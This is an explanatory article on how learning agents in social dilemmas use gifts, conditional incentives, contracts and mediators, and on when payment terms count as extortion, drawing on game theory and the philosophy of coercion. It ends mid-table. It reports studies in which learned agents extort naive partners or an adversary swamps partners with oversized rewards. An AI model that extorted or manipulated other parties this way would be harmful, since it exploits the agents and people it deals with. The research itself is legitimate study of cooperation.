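# Mediators and third-party-enforced payments as alternatives to direct incentives between AI agents

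## Direct payments between learning agents, and what a third party changes

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. When their rewards partly conflict, agents that each learn to pursue their own reward well can all end up badly off. One remedy is to let them pay or fine one another. Another is to add a third party, which may act for the agents, enforce the payments they agree on, or pay them itself. Much of the theory comes from economics, which has long studied side payments between people and firms.

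### The games

In a social dilemma, what is rational for each individual conflicts with what is rational for the group. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes two-player social dilemmas using four payoffs: for mutual cooperation, for mutual defection, for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation), and for cooperating with a defector. Cooperation can be undermined by greed, which is present when the temptation exceeds the payoff for mutual cooperation, and by fear, which is present when mutual defection pays more than cooperating with a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. In the version below, as in the other two games, the row player's payoff comes first.

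| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, whatever its partner does, and raises the partner's by 2. Each agent therefore does better by defecting, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Social welfare, the sum of all agents' payoffs, is 2 under mutual defection and 4 under mutual cooperation.

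The other two games come from *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025). One is a lopsided version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

| Asymmetric Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | -10, -10 |

The problem here is that the players disagree over which equilibrium to play. In one, the row player swerves and the column player goes straight, for a welfare of 3. In the other, the column player swerves and the row player goes straight, for a welfare of 2. The row player prefers the second, which is worse for the pair.

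Chicken also shows why Nash equilibrium is sometimes too weak a test. Suppose the row player moves first and the column player announces that it will go straight no matter what. If the row player believes this, it swerves, and neither gains by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is empty, because once the row player has gone straight, the column player gets 0 for swerving and -10 for crashing, so it will swerve. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out threats like this by requiring that no agent gain by deviating at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. The only subgame-perfect outcome here is that the row player goes straight and gets 2. A device that bound the column player to its announcement would reverse the result, which is one reason to be careful about giving agents such devices.

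| One-sided-cost game | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | -2, -2 |
| **B** | -2, -2 | 10, -3 |

In the one-sided-cost game, the column player always does better with A, so the row player chooses A too and both get 0. At B/B, the row player would gain 10 and the column player would lose 3, for a total welfare of 7. Any transfer between 3 and 10 from row to column at B/B would leave neither player worse off than at A/A. The size of the payment depends on who sets it and whether the other player can refuse.

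### Learning in such games

Most experiments use a Markov game rather than a single table of payoffs. A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state after the agents' joint action, and a reward function for each agent. A standard example is Cleanup, a small grid world with an orchard and a river. Apples are worth 1 to whoever picks them, but they stop growing if nobody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the river. Cooperation here is a whole course of behaviour, called a policy, rather than a single move as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers therefore compare the long-run returns of cooperative and selfish policies, and they call the game a sequential social dilemma if those returns satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma.

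In independent reinforcement learning, each agent improves its own policy on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that the usual result in social dilemmas is mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns an agent 1 less than defecting whatever its partner does, so an agent that follows the gradient of its own payoff lowers its probability of cooperating at every step.

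### Gifting

A direct peer incentive is a reward or penalty that one agent chooses to give another, with no third party involved. The simplest form is gifting. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced it by adding a "give" action to the agents' existing actions, and tested three rules. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver loses exactly what it gives. Under the other two, agents give from a budget that they cannot spend on themselves, so each gift adds new reward to the system. This budget is either fixed at 40 per episode or grows by 1 for every two apples collected.

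The test was Harvest, in which ten agents gather apples that regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so a stripped patch stays bare for the rest of the episode. Agents can also fire a tagging beam that removes another agent for 25 time steps. Returns collapsed both without gifts and under either budget rule between roughly the 1,500th and 3,500th training episodes, as the agents overharvested. Under the zero-sum rule, returns barely dipped, and the agents reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner.

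Lupu and Precup attribute the zero-sum result to accurate tagging rather than generosity. Early in training, agents often act at random and make gifts by accident, which under the zero-sum rule reduces the giver's reward. An agent can avoid this loss by tagging whoever stands in front of it, so the agents learned to tag accurately early on. Their tagging later kept the number of active harvesters low enough for the orchard to sustain. There was also some sign of real restraint, since with both beams switched off, zero-sum agents harvested more sustainably than the rest, though only for a stretch of training. Under all three rules, agents eventually stopped giving gifts, because each does best by keeping its own apples and accepting what others hand over.

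Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) proved in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that when a game with zero-sum gifts is played once, its pure-strategy Nash equilibria (those in which no agent randomises) are exactly those of the original game, with every gift set to zero. An agent's payoff in the game with gifts is its ordinary payoff, minus its own gift, plus its share of the others' gifts. Its own gift only lowers its payoff, so it gains by cutting that gift to zero, whatever the others do. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

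When a game has more than one equilibrium, gifts can still affect which one learners reach. Wang and colleagues tested this in Stag Hunt, where two agents get 2 each for hunting together, 1 for foraging, and a penalty for hunting alone. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria, and learners tend to settle on the safer option, foraging. Gifts brought modest gains at best. With a penalty of 10, none of 1,024 training runs ended in joint hunting without gifts, and 19.0% did with them. With a penalty of 2, the share fell from 25.4% without gifts to 22.0% with them. The effect of gifts in repeated play is less clear, because a policy can then depend on whether a gift arrived, and new equilibria may appear. Later work on contracts for learning agents used gifting as one of its baselines.

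### Rewards that depend on what the other agent does

Gifting does not make the reward conditional on the recipient's behavior. A defector will switch to cooperating if it receives a large enough reward only when it cooperates, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma above any reward above 1 is enough. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents agents that learn such conditions for themselves. Each agent in its method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), has an ordinary policy and an incentive function, which takes in the agent's observations and the other agents' latest actions and outputs a reward for each of them. In the experiments these rewards ranged from zero to a fixed maximum, so agents could reward others but not penalize them.

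The agents play an episode, and each updates its policy on the sum of its own reward and whatever the others gave it. They then play again with the updated policies. Each giver estimates how its incentives changed the others' learning and how that affected its own return from the environment, then adjusts its incentive function to increase that return minus a penalty for what it gave. A payment benefits the giver only after the recipient has learned from it, which typically takes many episodes, whereas standard reinforcement learning optimizes return within a single episode. When Yang and colleagues instead gave ordinary learners a "give reward" action, the learners succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

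For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the mathematics is short. Yang and colleagues used the payoffs above with 3 subtracted from each, which changes nothing strategically. In one learning step the recipient's probability of cooperating moves in proportion to

(reward for cooperating) - (reward for defecting) - 1.

The recipient's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver, so the giver's updates keep raising the reward for cooperating and lowering the reward for defecting until the expression turns positive. Two LIO agents therefore converge to mutual cooperation. However, the proof leaves out the cost of giving, and Yang and colleagues set the weight on that cost to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, so the agents lost nothing by rewarding each other.

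Giving rewards did reduce the giver's own reward in the Escape Room. In this game, one agent earns 10 by leaving through a door that opens only if another agent pulls a lever, and the agent who pulls it loses 1. Two LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. Ordinary learners finished below zero because they either stayed put or went to the closed door. In Cleanup, one LIO agent took up cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

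However, when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ordinary learner came to cooperate and the LIO agent defected. In the payoffs used here, the LIO agent gets 3 and the ordinary learner gets 0, so welfare is 3 instead of the 4 from mutual cooperation. Whether this counts as exploiting the ordinary learner depends on whether the definition includes the incentive as income. On the game's payoffs alone, the learner was exploited, because it would have had 1 under mutual defection. With the incentive included, it did at least as well as under mutual defection, or it would have stopped cooperating.

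Yang and colleagues wrote that it remained open how to stop an agent from "misusing the incentive function to exploit others", and noted that recipients in their method cannot reject an incentive. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) later confirmed the risk in simulated robot tasks. An adversary could give its partners a constant reward far larger than anything the task offered, which left them nothing to learn from and sharply cut the rate at which the group completed the task.

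Direct incentives can also be sensitive to changes in payoffs. When Altmann and colleagues rescaled and shifted the payoffs during training, in ways meant to preserve the underlying dilemma, cooperation under LIO fell in three of their four test games. Their own method avoids fixed payments. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours, each neighbour replies with the gap between its own average and that figure, and both adjust their rewards by the gap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim, so defecting alone earns 0. The method held up well when payoffs changed, but it depends on honest reports, because a false reply can impose an undeserved penalty.

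### Three roles for a third party

A third party can do three rather different jobs here. The Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to show each of them.

A third party can act for the agents, which requires no payments. From here on, a "mediator" is a third party that chooses actions only for agents that agree to let it, or "delegate" to it. (Game theorists also use the word for a party that only sends recommendations.) Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents when both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too, but at most 1 by staying out, because it then faces a defector.

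A third party can enforce transfers between the agents. A formal contract is an agreed rule that moves reward between agents depending on what happens, and the enforcer is the institution or program that carries it out. If both agents sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. The enforcer contributes no money and chooses no moves, but it makes the payment certain, which a voluntary gift is not.

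A third party can also pay the agents itself. If it promises each agent a little over 1 for cooperating, they will all cooperate. It can sometimes spend much less than this by promising payments for outcomes that never occur. Geffner and colleagues mention earlier work by Monderer and Tennenholtz that relies on this.

An agent can refuse to delegate or sign, a choice that LIO did not give its recipients. Being able to refuse may help protect an agent from extortion, but less so if the enforcer also backs commitments that one agent makes without anyone else's consent, because these can make threats as well as promises believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that binding commitments are a natural answer to a lack of trust but can also make extortion easier. The question is whether a third party can preserve the gains from cooperation while preventing extortionate terms.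 Terms may be called extortionate because a threat stands behind them or because they give one side nearly everything, and a safeguard against threats does not necessarily prevent lopsided shares.

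## What makes a payment term extortionate

The one-sided-cost game can produce both kinds of extortionate term. Playing B/B instead of A/A gains the row player 10 and costs the column player 3, so a deal to play B/B has a surplus of 7, where surplus is the total that agents gain by agreeing rather than refusing. Suppose the row player offers the column player 3.5 to play B. Under this deal, the column player gains 0.5 and the row player gains 6.5, which is 93% of the surplus. This term is lopsided because it gives nearly all the surplus to one party, though it leaves neither worse off than refusing would.

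Now suppose the row player first binds itself to play B whatever happens. If the column player refuses the deal, its best move is still A, but A now gives it -2 instead of 0. It will therefore accept a transfer of only 1.5, which leaves it with -1.5. This is a threat-backed term, one that an agent accepts only because another party deliberately made refusal worse. The column player ends up 0.5 better off than if it had refused, but 1.5 worse off than if it had never met the row player.

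Research on repeated games uses "extortion" in both senses. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) first define extortion as gaining advantages through force and threats, then describe extortioners as players who "demand and receive an excessive share of any surplus". *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) uses only the second sense, calling a strategy extortionate if it enforces a gap between its user's long-run payoff and the opponent's.

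### Threats, offers and the baseline

Philosophers have argued about how to distinguish threats from offers since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick holds that one party coerces another when it tries to prevent an action by credibly announcing that it will attach a bad consequence to it, and the other party refrains at least partly to avoid that consequence.

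An ordinary sale has the same form. A robber will hurt you if and only if you keep your wallet, just as a travel agent will withhold a holiday if and only if you keep your money. We can tell them apart by comparing the outcome that the recipient likes less with a baseline. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their wallets normally go unharmed, whereas the travel agent is making an offer because people who don't pay normally get no holiday.

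Comparing a proposal with what normally happens works as long as everyone agrees on what is normal. Nozick's best-known example is a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is entitled to. Nozick proposed using whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case. But then a company that cuts off electricity to customers who do not pay seems to be coercing them, since they would rather have it free.

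Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the usual starting point for current work, defines coercion by what the recipient of a proposal is entitled to. A proposal is coercive if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in and refusing would leave it worse off than it ought to be, typically because the proposer would violate its rights. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener reports a standard objection to views that define coercion in moral terms, which is that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone even if the order is legitimate.

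David Zimmerman proposed a baseline that does not depend on rights. Suppose an employer on an island offers a destitute person a job for very little pay. This is an offer if the employer merely found the person there, but Zimmerman counts it as coercive if the employer has been stopping people from building boats, because the person would have had something better without that interference.

The definition of a threat-backed term above is closest to Zimmerman's view, since it compares the outcome of refusing with what would have happened if nobody had deliberately made refusal worse. Each of the three baselines is awkward to apply to learning agents. What usually happens can be read from a log of past play, but if that is the baseline, an agent could harm others regularly for a while and then sell them relief, like the slave owner. Entitlements do not appear in a payoff table, so somebody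 has to assign them. Working out what would have happened otherwise requires guessing how an agent would behave if its demands could earn it nothing. A researcher can sometimes find out by retraining the agent without the power to make demands, but an outsider who sees only one contract cannot.

### Enforcing an unequal share without a contract

A player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can impose a lopsided division without signing anything or making any payment. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how. Let s_X and s_Y be the long-run average payoffs of an extortioner X and its partner Y, and let P be the payoff from mutual defection, which is 1 in the version used here. X can choose a strategy that guarantees

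s_X - P = k(s_Y - P), with k greater than 1,

whatever Y does. X needs to remember only the previous round. For k = 3, it can cooperate with the probabilities in the second column below.

| Last round (X, Y) | Chance that X cooperates next | Change in X's cooperation | X's payoff minus 1 | Y's payoff minus 1 | X's figure minus 3 times Y's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 0.8 | -0.2 | 1 | 1 | -2 |
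| C, D | 0.3 | -0.7 | -1 | 2 | -7 |
| D, C | 0.5 | +0.5 | 2 | -1 | 5 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column shows the change from X's last move to its chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In the long run these changes must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. Every entry in the last column is ten times the entry in the third, so the last column must also average zero, which is the equation above with k = 3. Y's behavior affects how often each row comes up, but it cannot change this ratio between the columns. Press and Dyson derived the general result by setting a determinant to zero, so these are called zero-determinant strategies. They also proved that a partner with a longer memory gains nothing from it.

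Suppose Y always cooperates. X then cooperates with probability 0.8 after cooperating and 0.5 after defecting, so in the long run it cooperates in five rounds out of seven. In those rounds both players earn 2, and in the others X earns 3 and Y earns 0. X therefore averages 16/7 (about 2.29) per round and Y averages 10/7 (about 1.43). Compared with mutual defection, X gains 9/7 and Y gains 3/7. Welfare is 26/7, a little below the 4 that full cooperation would give.

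Y's best response to this strategy is to cooperate every time. Y always receives a quarter of whatever the pair gains over mutual defection, so it can raise its own payoff only by raising the total, which is highest when Y always cooperates. In general, X takes a share of k/(k + 1) of this surplus. With k = 9, X takes nine tenths, and the payoffs are about 2.42 for X and 1.16 for Y. As k grows, Y's payoff approaches 1 and its gain from cooperating shrinks toward zero, which limits how large a share X can usefully demand.

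*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* notes that, by a long-established result called the folk theorem, repeated games of this kind have many equilibria, and that in most of them one player gets more than the other. Press and Dyson's new result was that one player alone can fix the ratio.

The division is therefore lopsided, and more so as k rises. Whether it is also backed by a threat depends on what X would otherwise have done. If Y refuses by always defecting, it gets 1. It would get the same by always defecting against an agent that always defects, which is what independent learners usually become, or, in the long run, against tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. By either comparison, X has not made refusal any worse. Y loses something by refusing only if X would otherwise have cooperated unconditionally,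 since Y could then have had 3. X could not push Y below 1 even if it tried. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012) points out that a player who always defects is sure of at least the mutual-defection payoff.

Tit for tat is the case k = 1. Like X's strategy, it answers defection with defection, but it leads to an even split. If X's defections count as a threat, so do tit for tat's. The two strategies differ in the size of the share X gets, and someone who thinks Y is entitled to an equal share could call X's terms coercive by Wertheimer's test. Under the definition used here, those terms are lopsided but, in most settings, not backed by a threat.

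If agents can fine each other, one can extort payments from the other. Suppose X and Y both defect and get 1 each per round. X then demands a payment of 1 per round and threatens a fine that would lower its own payoff by 1 and Y's by 2. Y gets 0 if it pays and -1 if it refuses. If Y learns by trying both, it will settle on paying and end up with less than the 1 it got before the demand. X has to impose the fine only when Y experiments with refusing. If Y refuses one round in ten, X averages 1.8 per round.

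### Refusing a lopsided share

Press and Dyson distinguish two types of partner. The first adjusts its behavior to raise its own score. When they simulated this type against an extortioner with k = 5, the extortioner reached its maximum score in all ten runs they plotted. The second type realizes that the extortioner might change its strategy in response. For that partner the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with little. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner is watching and may lower k, since the partner otherwise gives up score and gets nothing in return.

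Human players often refuse to cooperate with extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what their opponent was. Half the students faced extortionate programs, some with k = 3, and half faced generous programs, which were not designed to outscore their partners. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones, although the financial incentives to cooperate were similar. The extortionate programs earned more than their own partners but less than the generous programs. Cooperating 10% less against the k = 3 program cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

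In later experiments, this resistance faded under some conditions. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played for longer and knew they faced a computer. Extortion then earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortionate programs scored higher than they would have under mutual cooperation. This fits the ultimatum reading, since there is little point in punishing a program whose strategy will not change. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) studied human extortioners who received a bonus for being ahead. They kept extorting, and their partners tended to give in.

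A partner can also resist by fixing its own strategy, so that the extortioner has to adapt. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. In the game used here, one such strategy always cooperates after a round in which the other player cooperated, and cooperates with probability 0.2 otherwise. Against this partner, an extortioner gets 2 with k = 1, 1.6 with k = 3 and about 1.53 with k = 9, so its best choice is an equal split. Resisting also lowers the partner's payoff, which at k = 3 is 1.2 instead of the 1.43 it would get by giving in.

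### Agents that learn to extort

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies by hand. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that reinforcement learning can arrive at similar ones unaided. Their agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with each payoff 1 lower than the one used here. Some were naive learners, which update after each batch of games to do better in the next. Others were learning-aware agents, which observe a partner over many batches and maximize their total reward across all of them, so they benefit from influencing what the partner learns.

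The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners when paired with them, even if they began by always defecting. When Meulemans and colleagues then trained two of these extortioners against each other, both became cooperative. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other.

An extorted agent can still earn more than it would with a different partner. Meulemans and colleagues also used a two-player version of Cleanup, in which an agent can zap the other and freeze it for five time steps. The learning-aware agents got naive partners to clean more and zap less. Those partners still earned more than naive agents paired with agents trained by other methods.

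Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, dropped the division into two types of learner. Their agents were neural networks that took in the whole history of a 100-round game, so they could adapt to a partner during play without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning, and large language models do it too. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly drawn strategies, without being told which it was facing. Agents trained this way came to cooperate with each other.

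Weis and colleagues then tested the steps of this process separately. An agent trained only against the random opponents learned to identify its opponent and respond in its own best interest. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort it. In the payoffs used here, the extortioner averaged about 1.9 with the main training method, in which agents plan using a learned model of the game, and about 2.25 with A2C, a standard method. Mutual cooperation yields 2. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each one's attempts to exploit the other pushed the other towards cooperating, first within games and then, as the weights changed, across them.

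### Does cooperation need extortion?

These results raise an objection to the search for safeguards. If agents escape mutual defection because they can extort one another, a third party that removed all such pressure might also remove the cooperation it produces. Weis and colleagues found some direct support for this objection. Agents ended up defecting when the researchers told them whom they were playing or removed the random opponents.

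But both changes removed more than extortion. They also took away the agents' reason to learn about a partner during play, and with it their capacity to respond to any incentive, fair or unfair. Neither team ran a direct test, which would keep the varied opponents and block only the unequal demands, for instance by penalizing an agent for earning much more than its partner. There is some reason to think cooperation would survive, because agents are pushed towards it when a partner's cooperation depends on their own, as it also does with tit for tat. A partner that adapts gains more from cooperating with tit for tat than with an extortioner. It is less clear whether agents would discover a strategy like tit for tat as readily without the extra profit from extortion.

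Mutual extortion also does not reliably lead to cooperation. If two extortioners both keep to k = 3, each one's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Chen and Fu observe the same of extortioners in general. Cooperation therefore depends on whether and how the agents keep learning. Meulemans and colleagues examined an older method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which an agent simulates its partner's next few learning steps. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated few steps, but when they simulated many, they tried to extort each other and both earned little. In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

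The objection also applies to only one of the two meanings of extortion. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, no player can hold a partner's payoff below 1, so the pressure that produced cooperation came from demands for a lopsided share. This result is no reason to tolerate fines or other deliberate harm to agents that refuse. Neither team gave its agents contracts, which can secure cooperation without either side exploiting the other. The results are a fair argument against having a third party police every unequal bargain between learning agents, but a weak one against having it prohibit threats.

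### Hard cases

A monopolist who charges nearly everything a product is worth to the buyer imposes a lopsided term but makes no threat, because a buyer who refuses is no worse off than if the monopolist had never existed. The same is true of an agent that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it contract offer. Raising the price does not obviously turn the offer into a threat. *Coercion*, a 2026 course handout on Harry Frankfurt's theory, gives his view that a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than before but is only making them a poorer offer. The offer does become a threat if the monopolist has been keeping rivals out, like the employer who prevents boat-building, because the monopolist has then deliberately made refusal worse for the buyer.

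Whether a demand for payment is a threat or an offer can depend on what the other party is entitled to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes someone who comes across a drowning swimmer and demands an exorbitant fee for an easy, riskless rescue. The demand is a threat if the swimmer has a right to be rescued; otherwise it is an offer, though a morally ugly one.

A threat to stop helping is harder to classify. Suppose one agent in Cleanup has cleaned the river for a thousand episodes and now demands half of everyone's apples to continue. If the others refuse, they will be worse off than usual, but no worse off than if that agent had never been there. By definition, whether the term is threat-backed depends on what the agent would do if its demand could earn it nothing. If it would quit because cleaning no longer benefits it, it is offering to sell a service.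 An agent that makes the same demand in the same words, but would otherwise have gone on cleaning for the sake of its own apples, is making a threat, because it proposes to act against its own interest purely to make refusal hurt.

The last case is a demand backed by a threat that the threatener would gain from carrying out. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gains 1 by defecting and lowers the partner's payoff by 2. It might ask for 1.5 to cooperate instead. Since it would have defected anyway, the partner is better off paying, and the payment is an ordinary purchase. Gorr, whose account gives most weight to what the recipient wants, accepts the opposite verdict in a similar case, in which Smith coerces Jones by offering to give up watching television for a fee because Jones severely disapproves of it. Blackmail raises a related difficulty. Reporting a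 crime to the police is legitimate, but some philosophers whom Kiener discusses still count the threat to report it as coercive, because the threat has no proper connection to what the blackmailer demands.

Learning makes this last case unstable. An agent that enjoys a harmful habit and learns that others will pay it to stop has a reason to keep the habit even after it no longer enjoys it. Other agents that see the payments have a reason to take up the habit too. The harm then exists only because of the payments, and a term that began as a purchase is now backed by a threat, though its wording hasn't changed. An enforcer couldn't tell from the contract when this happened, and whether refusing to enforce it would then help the victim is a separate question.

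## Mediators that act for the agents that delegate to them

A mediator moves no money between agents, but it can still leave an agent with a bad outcome. It can choose actions for that agent that mostly benefit others, or have the agents that delegated act against one that refused. Agents delegate when they expect to do better by delegating than by refusing, so their choice depends as much on how the mediator responds to refusal as on what it does for the agents it represents.

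### A plan for every coalition

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz defined the mediator in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). A mediator has one plan for each coalition C of agents that might delegate to it. The plan gives a joint action for the members of C, or a probability distribution over joint actions. Agents outside C choose for themselves. In the general definition, agents can also send the mediator messages. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev report in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that Monderer and Tennenholtz proved the messages unnecessary, because a mediator whose plans depend only on who has delegated can support the same equilibria.

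Tennenholtz (2008), in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, works through the Prisoner's Dilemma with the mediator introduced earlier, which cooperates only if both agents delegate. With the payoffs used here, the game becomes:

| Mediated Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

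Delegating is always better than cooperating. It is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the partner delegates too, so an agent can delegate without guessing what its partner will do. However, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by delegating alone. Tennenholtz therefore uses a stricter concept, the strong equilibrium, in which no group of agents can all gain by deviating together. Joint delegation is a strong equilibrium, but mutual defection is not, because both agents gain if they switch to delegating together.

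In symmetric games, where every player faces the same choices and payoffs, there is always a mediator that makes joint delegation an equilibrium and achieves the highest possible welfare. It is harder to prevent groups of agents from deviating together. Tennenholtz reports a guarantee against such deviations by groups of up to k agents when k! divides the number of agents, but no general guarantee otherwise. Neither result covers asymmetric games, where agents are most likely to disagree about what the mediator should do.

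A mediator's plan can be a short list with one action for each possible number of delegators. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, each agent proposes a mediator by writing such a list, and the agents choose between the proposals by approval voting.

### Learning the plan

In a long game with many states, nobody knows in advance what a good plan looks like, so Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator as a learning agent alongside the others.

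Each ordinary agent learns only from its own reward and has one extra action, delegating to the mediator. The mediator sees which agents have delegated (the coalition) and what each of them observes, and it picks an action for each. Its reward is the sum of the coalition members' rewards. Like the agents, it has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates long-run returns. The mediator's critic estimates every agent's return under any coalition, whether or not the agent is a member. These estimates make it possible to compare what an agent gets by delegating with what it would have got by staying out.

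Write V_i(C) for agent i's expected return when the coalition is C. The simplest mediator, which Ivanov and colleagues call naive, maximizes the sum of V_i(C) over the members of C, separately for each C. Nothing in this objective gives agents a reason to join. Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints, writing C - i for the coalition without agent i and C + j for the coalition with agent j added:

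- Incentive compatibility: averaged over coalitions that include i, V_i(C) ≥ V_i(C - i).
- Encouragement: averaged over coalitions that leave out j, V_j(C + j) ≥ V_j(C).

Both constraints use averages because agents decide whether to delegate before they know who else will. In a one-shot game where agents decide independently, the constraints are the same inequality, requiring that delegating give an agent at least as high an average payoff as refusing. The mediator satisfies it under incentive compatibility by changing what it does for an agent that has joined, and under encouragement by changing what the coalition does when that agent has stayed out.

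To enforce the constraints, Ivanov and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on the constraints. When the mediator chooses an action for agent i, it acts as if its reward were

(sum of r_m over all m in C) + λ_i r_i - (sum of μ_j r_j over all j outside C),

where each r is an agent's reward, λ_i is the weight for incentive compatibility and μ_j is the weight for encouragement. After each round of training, the weights change as follows, with α a small step size:

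log λ_i ← log λ_i - α[V_i(C) - V_i(C - i)]

log μ_j ← log μ_j - α[V_j(C + j) - V_j(C)]

If agent i would do better outside, the first bracket is negative, λ_i rises, and the mediator puts more weight on that agent's own reward. If outsider j does better than it would inside, μ_j rises, and the mediator puts more weight on reducing j's reward. When agents already do better by delegating, both weights shrink toward zero, but they stay positive because the updates are applied to their logarithms. A solution always exists, because a mediator that copied what the agents would have done without it would satisfy both constraints.

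The constraints are not needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a mediator, agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a naive mediator, each agent delegated in about 96% of games, and the mediator learned to cooperate when both agents delegated and to defect when only one did.

### Free-riding on a coalition

With three or more agents, some can delegate to the mediator while another doesn't but still benefits. Ivanov and colleagues studied this in a public goods game where each of N agents either contributes one unit or keeps it. The game multiplies the total contribution by n, where 1 < n < N, and splits the result equally among all the agents. Each agent's payoff is its share minus its contribution.

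When N = 3 and n = 2, each unit contributed returns 2/3 to every agent, so the contributor loses 1/3, and nobody contributes without a mediator. If all three contribute, each gets 1. A coalition of two also gains by contributing, since each member gets 4/3 - 1 = 1/3 instead of 0. A naive mediator therefore contributes for any coalition of two or three.

The third agent can exploit this by staying out, which gets it 4/3 without contributing, whereas joining would get it 1. Neither of the two agents that delegate will leave, because the mediator contributes nothing for a lone delegator, so leaving would reduce the agent's payoff from 1/3 to 0. In the resulting equilibrium, the two delegating agents get 1/3 each and the third gets 4/3, for a total welfare of 2 instead of 3.

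Now suppose the mediator contributes for a coalition of two only with probability p. The outsider's expected payoff is then 4p/3, and each insider's is p/3. At p = 0.75 the outsider expects 1, the same as it would get by joining, and each insider expects 0.25. Any lower p would reduce the insiders' payoffs more than is needed to remove the outsider's advantage.

The trained mediator came close to this, contributing with probability 0.774 for two delegators and 0.996 for three. On average, delegating and staying out give almost the same payoff, as the constraint requires. The probability of 0.774 would be slightly too high if the other two agents always delegated, since an outsider then gets 1.03. But each agent delegated only about 92% of the time, and an agent gains about 0.26 by joining a lone delegator.

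The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, along with how often agents delegated.

| Agents | Multiplier n | Reward, no mediator | Reward, naive | Reward, constrained | Delegation, naive | Delegation, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
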